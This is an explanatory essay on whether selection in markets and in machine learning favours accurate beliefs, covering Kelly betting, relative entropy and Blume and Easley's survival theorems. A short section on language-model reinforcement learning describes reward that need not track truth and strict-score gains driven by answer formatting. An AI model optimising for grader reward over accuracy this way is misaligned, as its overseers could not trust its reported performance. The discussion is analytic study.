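# Does selection in learning favor accurate beliefs or merely rewarded ones?

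## What does it mean for selection to favor a belief?

In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs until those traders set prices. Training a machine learning system strengthens some of its internal rules and weakens others according to the reward they bring. A related question is whether the strengthened rules are the ones that represent the world accurately.

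A biased coin shows why the answer is not obvious. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, independently on each flip, and three predictors estimate the chance of heads. The first estimates 60%, which is correct, the second estimates 50%, and the third estimates 100%.

Suppose three predictors bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One is certain of heads, one gives heads a 50% chance, and one gives it 60%. Each starts with $100, may stake any part of its money on each flip at even odds, and keeps the winnings in play. The certain predictor stakes everything and loses it all at the first tails. The 50% predictor has no reason to bet and still has $100 at the end. The 60% predictor can do far better than either, but only if it limits its stakes. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that staking everything on each flip maximizes a bettor's expected capital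 but, if the game never stops, ruins the bettor with probability one. Capital grows fastest in the long run when the bettor stakes a fixed fraction of it, which is 20% for this coin. A predictor with exactly the right belief can therefore still go broke by staking too much.

Changing the payment rule can change which predictor does best. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week without reinvesting his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, and will almost surely get ahead of anyone who splits it. The certain predictor bets this way automatically, and so finishes level with a 60% predictor who understands the rules and ahead of one who hedges. If the rewards come from an audience that likes firm answers, the certain predictor may beat everyone.

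Selection favors a belief when its holders' share of the total wealth, probability or influence grows at the expense of others. Whether this happens depends on how the holders are rewarded as well as on what they believe. Economists say that a trader vanishes if the trader's share goes to zero in the long run, and survives otherwise.

### How wrong a belief is

Probability here means a degree of belief. No single flip can refute the claim that heads has a 60% chance, but a long run of flips can. The first test of a predictor is therefore calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Claims made with 60% confidence should come true 60% of the time. The certain predictor fails badly because it claims 100% and is right in only 60% of cases. But a predictor can pass this test without knowing much. Someone who could foresee each flip would say 100% or 0% every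 time and would be exactly as well calibrated as the 60% predictor, despite knowing much more.

The second measure is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the distance of a believed distribution from the true one. If p(s) is the true probability of outcome s and q(s) is the believed probability, then

relative entropy = sum over all outcomes s of p(s) × ln[ p(s) / q(s) ].

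For the 50% predictor this is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020, and for the 60% predictor it is zero. This small gap accumulates with every flip. Over 300 flips with the expected 180 heads, the 60% belief gives the observed sequence about 420 times the probability that the 50% belief gives it. For the certain predictor the relative entropy is infinite, because that belief assigns zero probability to something that happens 40% of the time. The Cornell economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley use the same measure for traders. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) excludes from its model any trader who rules out a possible event, on the ground that such a trader would not survive anyway.

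A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest when forecasters report the probability they actually believe. One such rule gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened. Under this rule, a forecaster with a wrong belief scores lower on average than one who reports the true probability, and the difference is exactly the relative entropy. Another rule penalizes the squared difference between forecast and outcome. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 for the 60% predictor, 0.25 for the 50% predictor and 0.40 for the certain one. A binary reward, by contrast, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the forecaster's confidence, so the 60% predictor and the certain predictor both answer "heads" every time and get the same reward.

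### Belief, statement and action

So far "belief" has meant several things that can differ. A system may represent the coin internally as 60% heads, give a different number when asked, and bet in a way that matches neither.

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that heads had a 60% chance. Participants could keep what they won, up to $250. Someone who bet a steady 10% to 20% of their money on heads each flip had about a 95% chance of reaching that cap, but 21% of the participants reached it. Another 28% went bust. Eighteen people bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at some point.

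Doubt about the coin explains only part of this. Of those who answered a question about it afterwards, 75% said they believed the coin had the 60% bias. The 13 people who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a run of heads, which Haghani and Dewey take as a sign of familiar errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due". We could describe such a person as holding the right belief and acting against it, or as holding a second belief about the next flip that the questionnaire did not reveal. We can't tell from the betting record alone which description is right. Either way, the money each person ended up with depended on their bets and on luck.

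For the same experiment, Haghani and Dewey calculate that a bettor who acts on the belief by following Kelly's rule gains 0.0201 in the logarithm of wealth per flip. This equals the relative entropy computed above. At even odds, a bettor who stakes the right amount increases the logarithm of wealth at a rate equal to the error in the belief "50%", measured by relative entropy.

### Where the economic idea came from

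The founding argument deliberately set beliefs aside and considered only results. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, was responding to a dispute over whether firms maximize profits, given how little managers can know about the future. Alchian argued that economists did not need to settle the question, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning lay behind their decisions.

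In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travelers will still be driving later, although none of them planned their route. The survivors were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes too, again without any traveler having learned anything.

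Alchian makes two qualifications. Survivors need only do better than their actual competitors, which may be much less than doing well. Long survival is also weak evidence of skill when there are many starters. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

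Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize their returns. He argued that a business whose behavior happens to fit that assumption will prosper and acquire resources, while one whose behavior does not will tend to lose them. In the 1960s, work on stock prices applied this kind of reasoning to beliefs instead of firms. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that if any group of traders forecast prices consistently better than average, they would accumulate wealth, their forecasts would carry more and more weight, and the price would move closer to the true value. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, report that they coined the term "market selection hypothesis" after they began to think about the problem in 1981.

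Sources disagree about who first proposed the market selection hypothesis. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, names Alchian and Friedman as the first to articulate it. In 2006 Blume and Easley described the selection of accurate traders as an old Chicago School argument "often attributed (incorrectly) to Milton Friedman". Yet a year later Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, listed Friedman with Cootner and Eugene Fama among those who argue that asset markets select for rational investors. The disagreement probably arises because the answer depends on which claim one means. Alchian made the general argument from survival before Friedman did, and the version about forecasters is much easier to find in Cootner than in Friedman's passage on firms.

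Alchian's argument works even though his travelers have no accurate beliefs. Cootner makes the stronger claim that the winners' forecasts are better. Economists have since proved that claim for some kinds of economy and found others in which it fails, as Blume and Easley (2010) summarize in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*.

### Why a trained model raises the same question

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model is given a large amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word at each point (strictly, every next token, which may be a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that actually came next. The model's score is the logarithm of that probability, which is a proper scoring rule, so if the text reports heads for 60% of coin flips, the model scores best by giving heads a 60% probability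 on the next such flip. This prediction is accurate about the text, but it is accurate about the coin only if the text reports the flips faithfully.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, lay out the steps. The model acts as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. The training program draws several responses, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each a number called the reward, and the program adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. The quantity to maximize is the average of

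reward / c − relative entropy of the new policy with respect to the old one,

where c is a constant that sets how much the reward counts. Relative entropy measured distance from the truth in the case of the coin. Here it measures distance from an earlier version of the model, and it serves to keep the model's language from degrading. Nothing in the formula refers to the truth unless the reward does.

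In this setup the model's only actions are tokens, so stating "60%" is an action like any other. The grader scores the text, so two internal states that lead to the same responses earn the same reward. Training can change what the model represents internally, because it alters the network that produces the text, but reward affects those representations only through what the model says and does.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) illustrates how shallow the change can be. After short training runs on mathematics problems, accuracy under strict scoring rose strongly, as did the rate at which models put their answers in the expected tags, but accuracy under lenient scoring changed only modestly. One of the internal features that tracked reward most closely responds to paragraph breaks. Someone who looked only at the strict score could have concluded that the models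 had become much better at mathematics. Longer training may well produce deeper changes.

Training resembles a market because many heuristics compete inside one model. A heuristic is any internal rule or sub-policy that produces predictions or actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) made this competition visible by teaching a small language model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation, one working forward from the starting value and one working backward from the result. Forward reasoning suits puzzles that ask for the result, and backward reasoning suits puzzles that ask for an unknown starting value. After learning from examples that mixed the two methods at random, the model also chose between them at random and solved about 80% of the puzzles. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles,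 with reward only for a correct final answer, then raised this to at least 95%. Models taught only one method leveled off at roughly 50% to 60% on the harder puzzles.

Most of the gain came from matching each puzzle to the better of two methods the model already had, and a smaller part came from carrying out the methods more reliably. The model kept using both methods, in proportions that followed the mix of training puzzles. When three quarters of the puzzles suited forward reasoning, about three quarters of the model's solutions came to use it.

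Selection of this kind can only work on behavior that is already present, as Blume and Easley point out for firms. Clay and colleagues found a similar limit in language models when they rewarded only the exact reproduction of a film quotation. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do it reliably, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. The limit is less strict than in a market with a fixed set of traders, however. When the reward gave partial credit for getting closer, training could teach behavior that the model had almost no chance of producing at first.

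A belief can also become more common in a model without being accurate or earning reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can amplify or suppress traits that the reward does not target, where a trait is a measurable property of a model's outputs or internal activity. A false belief that tends to occur in the same responses as a rewarded skill could therefore spread along with the skill.

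## When do markets drive out traders with wrong beliefs?

Economists have analyzed in detail one kind of market in which selection favors accuracy. Blume and Easley introduce it in *The Market Organism* with an example that, like the biased coin, has two possible outcomes per round.

Before each flip, traders can buy heads tickets, which pay $1 each if the coin lands heads, and tails tickets, which pay $1 each if it lands tails. Traders can therefore bet on every possible outcome, so the market is complete. In each round, every trader consumes part of their wealth and spends the rest on tickets. The total amount available to consume is the same every round. All traders have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. They share a discount factor β, a number below 1 that gives the value of consumption next round relative to consumption now.

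Such a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth in each round and invests the remaining fraction β. Suppose the trader believes that heads has probability b, and spends a fraction a of the investment on heads tickets at a price of q dollars each. Apart from interest, the expected logarithm of the return is

b × ln(a / q) + (1 − b) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − q)).

Since ln(a / q) equals ln a − ln q, the price changes the value of this expression but not which a is best. The best choice is a = b, so a trader who believes heads has a 60% chance puts 60% of the investment into heads tickets and 40% into tails tickets, whatever the tickets cost.

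Kelly had found the same rule for a gambler, who "ignores the posted odds" and divides the money according to the probabilities. The rule agrees with the 20% stake that Kelly's formula gives for this coin at even odds, because $40 of a $60 bet on heads cancels out a $40 bet on tails, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads. Kelly used the logarithm because each bet multiplies the capital when a gambler reinvests winnings, so the logarithms of the returns add up and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. This reason doesn't depend on how much the gambler enjoys money. Kelly took the odds as given, whereas in Blume and Easley's market they come from the traders.

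### How the price forms and wealth moves

Suppose a trader who believes 60% and a trader who believes 50% each invest $100. Together they spend $110 on heads tickets and $90 on tails tickets. Whichever way the coin lands, the winning tickets must pay out the whole $200, so there are 200 tickets of each kind. Heads tickets therefore cost 110/200, or 55 cents, and tails tickets cost 45 cents. The price of a heads ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth:

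price of heads = sum over all traders of (share of wealth × believed probability of heads).

At these prices the 60% trader gets about 109 heads tickets and 89 tails tickets, and the 50% trader gets about 91 and 111. If the coin lands heads, the 60% trader has 1.2 times as much money as the 50% trader, which is 0.6/0.5. If it lands tails, the 60% trader has 0.8 times as much, which is 0.4/0.5. Every flip multiplies the ratio of their wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the outcome.

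When the odds were fixed at even, the 50% predictor had no reason to bet and kept the original $100. Here, tails tickets sell for 45 cents and this trader thinks they are worth 50, so the trader holds more of them than heads tickets and loses money on average.

### The market as a Bayesian learner

An observer who never bets might think the coin lands heads either 60% or 50% of the time and consider the two equally likely. This observer gives heads on the first flip a probability of 55%, which is also the price. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.5, raising its probability to about 54.5%. The 60% trader's share of total wealth after heads is 109/200, again about 54.5%.

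The two calculations are the same, so they agree after any sequence of flips. Each trader's share of wealth corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and the price corresponds to the observer's forecast for the next flip. Blume and Easley conclude that "The market is a Bayesian learner." No trader has to learn anything. The 50% trader is as sure of 50% at the end as at the start, and the price moves only because wealth moves between traders.

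The match is exact only for traders with logarithmic utility and equal discount factors. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, proved a looser version for other attitudes to risk. If traders discount the future equally and total resources stay within fixed limits, today's price of a dollar paid only after a given sequence of flips stays within a constant factor of the value Bayes' rule implies, however long the sequence. Blume and Easley had conjectured this in 1993.

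### How quickly the 50% trader loses

Each flip moves the natural logarithm of the wealth ratio by an average of about 0.020 in favor of the 60% trader, which is the relative entropy already calculated for the 50% belief. If the two traders start with equal wealth, the 50% trader holds 1% of the total when the ratio reaches 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 228 flips at the average rate.

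The table gives the same calculation for other wrong beliefs, each against a 60% trader with the same starting wealth.

| Believed chance of heads | Relative entropy (nats per flip) | Flips to fall to 1% of total wealth at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.311 | 15 |
| 70% | 0.0226 | 203 |
| 50% | 0.0201 | 228 |
| 55% | 0.0051 | 902 |
| 59% | 0.0002 | about 22,000 |

For small errors, relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so a belief that is half as wrong takes about four times as long to eliminate. The 50% trader's share of wealth grows over any stretch in which heads comes up less than about 55% of the time, and after 228 flips that trader still has about a 6% chance of being richer than the other by luck.

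The 60% trader gains less as the market becomes more accurate. At a price of 55 cents, the logarithm of this trader's wealth grows by about 0.005 per flip on average, which is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the price. At 60 cents it does not grow. Kelly observed that a gambler who knows the probabilities profits from any departure from fair odds, and at 60 cents the odds are fair. The logarithm of the 50% trader's wealth still falls by about 0.020 per flip on average at that price.

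### From the example to a general theorem

The example depends on logarithmic utility, which makes traders bet exactly in proportion to their beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, summarizes Blume and Easley's 1992 result about traders who all save by the same rule. Those who maximize the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody does this, the most prosperous traders need not be those with the most accurate predictions.

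In the coin example, suppose a trader correctly believes that heads has a 60% chance but has a relative risk aversion (the standard measure of dislike for gambles) of only one third, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. If heads tickets cost 50 cents, this trader's best choice is to put 77% of the investment on heads. A 77–23 split is further from the true 60–40 than an even split is, with a relative entropy of 0.073 against 0.020. Despite being right about the coin, the trader therefore loses ground to someone who believes 50% and splits evenly, if both save the same fraction of their wealth.

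Sandroni let traders choose how much to save. Among traders with the same discount factor, those who make accurate predictions then prosper and the rest lose their wealth. The coin market shows why. The bold trader considers heads tickets at 50 cents such a bargain that they consume less to buy more of them. With a discount factor of 0.8, the 50% trader saves 80% of their wealth in each round and the bold trader saves about 90%. While the bold trader is still a small part of the market, this extra saving more than makes up for the reckless bets. The logarithm of the bold trader's wealth grows by about 0.06 per flip relative to the 50% trader's.

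In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to any allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Complete markets produce such allocations. In all of them, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many traders, that none of them rules out anything that can happen, and that total resources stay between fixed upper and lower limits. It also assumes that the value of a little more consumption rises without limit as a trader's consumption approaches zero.

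### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The proof compares two traders after the same history of flips. Both face the same price for consumption in that history. Each buys more until the benefit of one more unit, discounted for time and multiplied by the probability the trader gave to that history, is in proportion to the price. Dividing one trader's condition by the other's removes the price. If trader 1 believes 50% and trader 2 believes 60%, then after t flips

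marginal utility of trader 1 / marginal utility of trader 2 = constant × (β₂ / β₁)^t × (probability trader 2 gave to the history / probability trader 1 gave to it),

where marginal utility means the value to a trader of a little more consumption.

With equal discount factors, only the last ratio changes over time. It is about 420 after 300 typical flips and grows without limit. Trader 2 can't consume more than the total available, so trader 2's marginal utility can't fall below some positive level. Trader 1's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if trader 1's consumption falls toward zero. A trader's attitude to risk determines how much consumption must fall to produce a given rise in marginal utility, so it affects how fast trader 1's consumption falls, but not whether it approaches zero.

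Trader 1 agrees to every step of this. The trader thinks heads has a 50% chance, so a long history with 60% heads seems extremely unlikely, and the trader gladly gives up consumption in such histories in exchange for more in others. But the actual history does have 60% heads, so it is one in which the trader gave up consumption.

For independent flips, Blume and Easley reduce the comparison to one number per trader, the survival index:

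survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs.

The logarithm of the ratio of the two traders' marginal utilities, divided by the number of flips, converges to the difference between their indexes. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. With a discount factor of 0.95 for everyone, the index is about −0.051 for the 60% trader and −0.071 for the 50% trader. Because they share a discount factor, only accuracy separates them; if discount factors differed, enough patience could make up for a wrong belief. Blume and Easley define a similar index for cases where the chance of heads depends on the previous flip. It averages the relative entropy of the trader's forecasts after heads and after tails, weighted by how often each occurs.

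The limit on total resources matters because the proof requires trader 2's marginal utility to stay above some positive level. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, drop the limit and study two traders who differ only in their beliefs. The less accurate trader still vanishes if relative risk aversion stays bounded. If risk aversion instead grows without bound as consumption rises, the traders' marginal utilities may differ greatly while their consumption differs only a little, and the less accurate trader can survive. Kogan and colleagues doubt that the market selection hypothesis extends much beyond these cases.

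### When nobody is right

None of this requires any trader to have the correct belief. Suppose one trader believes 50% and another believes 70%, and they start with equal wealth and equal discount factors. A heads ticket then costs 60 cents, which is exactly the right price, although each trader is wrong by ten percentage points. The 50% trader has a slightly lower relative entropy (0.0201, against 0.0226 for the 70% trader), so in the long run that trader takes all the wealth and the price settles at 50 cents. Selection here turns a correct price into a wrong one. This takes a very long time because the two traders are almost equally inaccurate. It takes roughly 115,000 flips for the 50% trader to have a 98% chance of being ahead.

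*The Market Organism* opens with an investment executive's remark that the stock market "knows better than the analysts do". Blume and Easley reply that selection alone gives no reason to believe this. If one trader has a higher survival index than everyone else, prices converge to that trader's belief, even if that belief is wrong.

Comparing traders two at a time can also mislead when nobody is right. In an example from Massari, two equally inaccurate traders forever take turns being richer. In the coin market, one could believe 50% and the other about 69.5%. A third trader always adopts the belief of whoever has recently done best, but switches only after the new leader has pulled ahead, and so misses the gains that put the leader there. These small losses add up until the third trader is ruined, even if trading costs nothing.

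Massari solves this problem by comparing each trader with the market as a whole. When discount factors are equal, a trader vanishes if and only if their beliefs are less accurate than the forecasts that Bayes' rule produces from all the traders' beliefs together. An earlier theorem by Blume and Easley compares traders in pairs and would wrongly imply that the imitator ends up with everything.

### Traders who learn

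The traders discussed so far never change their beliefs, but real traders do. Even a trader who eventually learns the truth can be driven out of the market.

A trader who starts out thinking that every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and who updates by Bayes' rule, will estimate a chance very close to 60% after seeing 180 heads in 300 flips. A second trader who started with the same wealth but believed 60% from the beginning will have about 14 times as much money by then, because the first trader made poor bets early on. After 30,000 flips with the same proportion of heads, the second trader will have about 140 times as much. The first trader's share of the wealth keeps shrinking toward zero even though that trader's forecasts become almost perfect.

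The learner's decline is far slower than that of a trader who never learns. After those first 300 flips, the 60% trader is about 420 times as rich as the 50% trader, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of flips, while the ratio of the 60% trader's wealth to the learner's grows only as the square root.

Learners who consider more possibilities do worse. Blume and Easley describe Bayesian learners who have equal discount factors and all consider the truth possible, but must estimate different numbers of parameters. After t rounds, the logarithm of wealth of a learner with d parameters is about (d/2) × ln t lower than that of a trader who knew the truth from the start. A learner who allows the chance of heads to depend on the previous flip must estimate two numbers instead of one, and so gradually loses everything to the learner with the simpler model. Both end up with the right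 forecast, so the long-run price is the same whichever of them owns the wealth.

This preference for simple models holds only if the simple model contains the truth. If each flip actually depended on the previous one, the one-parameter learner would never learn this and would lose to the other learner at an exponential rate. Blume and Easley find that, other things being equal, markets favor Bayesians who consider the truth possible and, among them, those with smaller parameter spaces.

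Traders can also misread the evidence they learn from. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) studies traders who estimate a changing rate of economic growth from total output and a public signal. When they disagree only about the average growth rate, the trader with the most accurate belief eventually dominates. A trader who wrongly dismisses an informative signal as noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

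### How long elimination takes

The theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds. In the coin market, the 50% trader, who is clearly wrong, falls to 1% of total consumption after about 228 flips if both traders have logarithmic utility, which means a relative risk aversion of 1. More cautious traders make smaller bets, so money moves more slowly. If both traders have a relative risk aversion of 5, the same fall takes about 1,140 flips.

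Massari showed that caution can even let a less accurate trader decline more slowly than a more accurate one. Suppose a 60% trader already owns nearly everything. A trader who believes 55% and has logarithmic utility then loses about 0.0051 per flip in the logarithm of consumption, while one who believes 50% but has a relative risk aversion of 5 loses only about 0.0040. Without the 60% trader, the 55% trader would have driven out the 50% trader.

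Financial markets give much weaker evidence than a coin with a strong bias. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) modeled an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate, and found that selection is excessively slow with realistic parameters. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an investor believes the average is 2.5%. If growth follows a normal distribution, the relative entropy is about 0.014 nats a year. Even with logarithmic utility, this investor would take about 330 years to fall from half of the total wealth to 1%.

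Elimination is faster when investors can be wrong about many things at once. If traders bet on ten independent coins in each round and the 50% trader is wrong about all of them, the losses add up, and what took 228 rounds takes about 23. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) finds that, in a calibrated model with many assets, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies of single-asset economies, where similar investors did only modestly worse than rational ones.

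How quickly markets drive out a trader with wrong beliefs depends heavily on how many separate bets expose that trader's errors. Even 25 years is a large part of an investor's career, though, and the theorems assume a fixed group of traders who live forever. If new traders with wrong beliefs keep arriving as the old ones lose their money, such beliefs can continue to affect prices.

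## When do traders with wrong beliefs survive?

The theorem that accurate traders win assumes that all traders discount the future equally, can bet on every outcome, and have preferences of a standard form. If any of these conditions fails, a trader with wrong beliefs may survive, and sometimes the accurate trader vanishes instead.

### Patience

Suppose the 60% trader has a discount factor of 0.95. The 50% trader's error lowers their survival index by 0.0201, so to have the higher index they must be more patient, with a discount factor above 0.95 × e^0.0201, or about 0.969.

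With logarithmic utility, the 60% trader consumes 5% of their wealth in every round, while a 50% trader with a discount factor of 0.98 consumes only 2%. Bad bets lower the logarithm of the 50% trader's relative wealth by about 0.020 per flip on average, but saving more raises it by about 0.031. If the two start with equal wealth and these average rates hold, the 50% trader owns 99% of the total wealth after about 420 flips. The price of a heads ticket then settles near 50 cents. Blume and Easley point out that when discount factors differ, prices need not converge to the most accurate belief in the market.

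Patience can't make up for every error. Discount factors are below 1, so against an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95, patience can add at most 0.051 per flip. That is enough for traders with beliefs between about 44% and 75% to survive, but a trader who believes 90% can't be patient enough.

How often people bet also matters. The figures above apply if the traders discount by 5% a year and the coin is flipped once a year. If it is flipped every day, the 50% trader loses 365 times as much per year from the error, while the yearly advantage from patience stays the same. Patience could then offset an error of only about 0.8 percentage points. For slow-moving quantities such as economic growth, a small difference in patience can matter more than a substantial error. The investor in the last section who overestimated growth by half a percentage point lost about 0.014 per year, so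 they would survive with a discount factor about 1.4% higher.

Firms can fail for a similar reason. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which owners decide how much profit to leave in the firm. Owners who maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends never let retained earnings rise above some limit, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm. The best rule for the owners therefore does not give the firm its best chance of surviving.

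### Bets that nobody can place

Now suppose everyone has the same discount factor, but each round has two coins, one silver and one gold. Traders can buy tickets only on the silver coin. A trader might be certain that the gold coin always lands heads. If nobody's income depends on the gold coin, this belief never affects what the trader buys, so it never costs them money.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove a general version of this. For every asset a trader is willing to hold at the going price,

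price = sum over outcomes of (believed probability × value of an extra dollar in that outcome × asset's payout) / value of an extra dollar now.

Each asset gives one equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities the trader assigns to the outcomes. When there are as many independent assets as outcomes, only one set of probabilities fits the trader's behavior. With fewer assets, many sets can fit, including some that stay far from the truth forever. This requires at least two fewer assets than outcomes, because the probabilities must also add up to 1, as Coury and Sciubba note in an earlier version of the paper. If a trader survives in such a market, a trader with one of these other beliefs would have behaved identically and survived too.

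They also show that wrong beliefs can survive and affect prices, even when the mistaken trader is less patient. Suppose two traders can bet on a coin only by trading heads tickets, and both receive the same income in every round. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 values a heads ticket at 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 cents. A trader with a discount factor of 0.90 who believes heads has a 63.3% chance also values it at 57 cents. Neither wants to trade, so both live on their incomes forever.

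If the impatient trader learned the true chance, they would value the ticket at 54 cents and start selling tickets to pay for consumption now, which their mistake had kept them from doing. Opening a market in tails tickets would also lead the two to trade, because the accurate trader values a tails ticket at 38 cents and the impatient trader values it at 33 cents. In the long run, the impatient trader would then vanish.

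#### When optimists save more

Errors go unpunished in the examples so far, but Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets they can also drive accurate traders out. If some traders are too optimistic about an asset, they push up its price. Accurate traders see that saving will now earn a poor return, so they consume more and save less. This is the best choice for them, but their wealth shrinks relative to the optimists'.

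For example, suppose the only asset is a share in an orchard whose harvest grows by 20% after heads and shrinks by 20% after tails, and nobody can bet on the coin separately. All traders have a discount factor of 0.95 and a relative risk aversion of one half. If everyone knows that the chance of heads is 60%, the orchard is worth 27 times its current harvest. If optimists who think the chance is 70% own nearly everything, it is worth 59 times its harvest. At that price, an accurate trader consumes 5.4% of their wealth each round, while an optimist consumes 1.7%. Both earn the same return on their savings because there is only one asset to buy. The accurate trader's wealth therefore shrinks by about 4% per round relative to the optimist's, and their share of total wealth approaches zero.

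The result depends on how people respond to returns. With logarithmic utility, everyone in the orchard economy saves 95% of their wealth whatever they believe, so the shares never change. With a relative risk aversion of 2, optimists save less than accurate traders, but pessimists save more. Someone who thinks heads has only a 50% chance would eventually own the orchard. This illustrates Blume and Easley's point that attitudes to risk can affect survival in incomplete markets, although they don't in the theorem for complete markets.

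*Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2014) compares a trader who knows how income evolves with one who is still learning by Bayes' rule. The learner loses wealth in complete markets, but wealth flows the other way when a risk-free bond is the only asset. In that economy, a trader who overestimates the chance of hard times can't buy overpriced insurance, so they save more and become richer.

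### Noise traders and risk

Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. In a 1990 paper, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that these traders can earn higher expected returns than traders with accurate beliefs because noise traders take more risk. Blume and Easley reply that survival does not depend on expected returns.

Suppose an outsider offers even odds on every flip of the coin. A trader with logarithmic utility who believes the chance of heads is 70% stakes 40% of their money on heads each time and earns 8% per flip on average. One who correctly believes it is 60% stakes 20% and earns 4%. But the logarithm of the first trader's wealth falls by about 0.002 per flip on average, while the second's rises by 0.020. The first trader's higher average return comes from a few very lucky runs, as it does for a bettor who stakes everything.

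In a 1991 paper, the same four economists made the stronger claim that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. This can happen when accurate traders are very cautious. With a relative risk aversion of 5, the trader who correctly believes heads has a 60% chance stakes only about 4% of their wealth on heads at even odds, and the logarithm of their wealth grows by 0.007 per flip. An equally cautious trader who believes the chance is 88% stakes 20%, the fraction Kelly's formula recommends, because the false belief offsets their caution. The logarithm of their wealth grows by 0.020 per flip, so if both traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the overconfident one eventually becomes richer.

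This result depends on someone continuing to sell heads tickets for 50 cents. In the 1991 paper, prices come from outside the model, so the traders are not trading with each other. If they set the price themselves, heads tickets cost 60 cents when the accurate trader owns nearly everything, and at that price the 88% trader loses about 0.012 per flip. If the 88% trader owned nearly everything instead, heads tickets would cost 88 cents, and the accurate trader would buy tails tickets and gain about 0.086 per flip.

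Such an outsider isn't always necessary, however. If total output is risky, cautious traders will hold shares only at a discount, and optimists collect more of this reward because they hold more shares. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, study two equally cautious traders who start with half of the economy's stock each. One knows the true growth rate and the other does not. All prices come from their trades, but they consume only once, at the end. In this model,

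average of ln(mistaken trader's consumption / accurate trader's consumption) = [(γ − 1)η − η²/2] × σ²T / γ,

where γ is relative risk aversion, σ is the volatility of growth, T is the length of time, and the mistaken trader overestimates the growth rate by ησ². The expression is positive when η lies between 0 and 2(γ − 1). With a relative risk aversion of 5 and a volatility of 3 percentage points a year, a trader who overestimates annual growth by anything up to 0.72 percentage points eventually takes all the wealth. Pessimists and extreme optimists vanish. With logarithmic utility γ is 1, so every mistaken trader vanishes.

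The optimists win here because no one can consume anything before the end. Optimists with a relative risk aversion above 1 would normally consume more now because they expect to be rich. In *Market Selection*, Kogan and colleagues let traders consume throughout, and the accurate trader wins whenever relative risk aversion is bounded. The optimists still earn more by taking more risk, but they consume too much of what they earn.

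### Influence on prices without wealth

Kogan and colleagues show that traders who lose their wealth can still influence prices, contrary to what economists had usually assumed. In their simplest example, a stock pays a random dividend between 0 and 1 on a single future date, with higher dividends more likely, and a bond pays 1 for certain. If one trader with logarithmic utility owns everything, the stock is worth half a bond.

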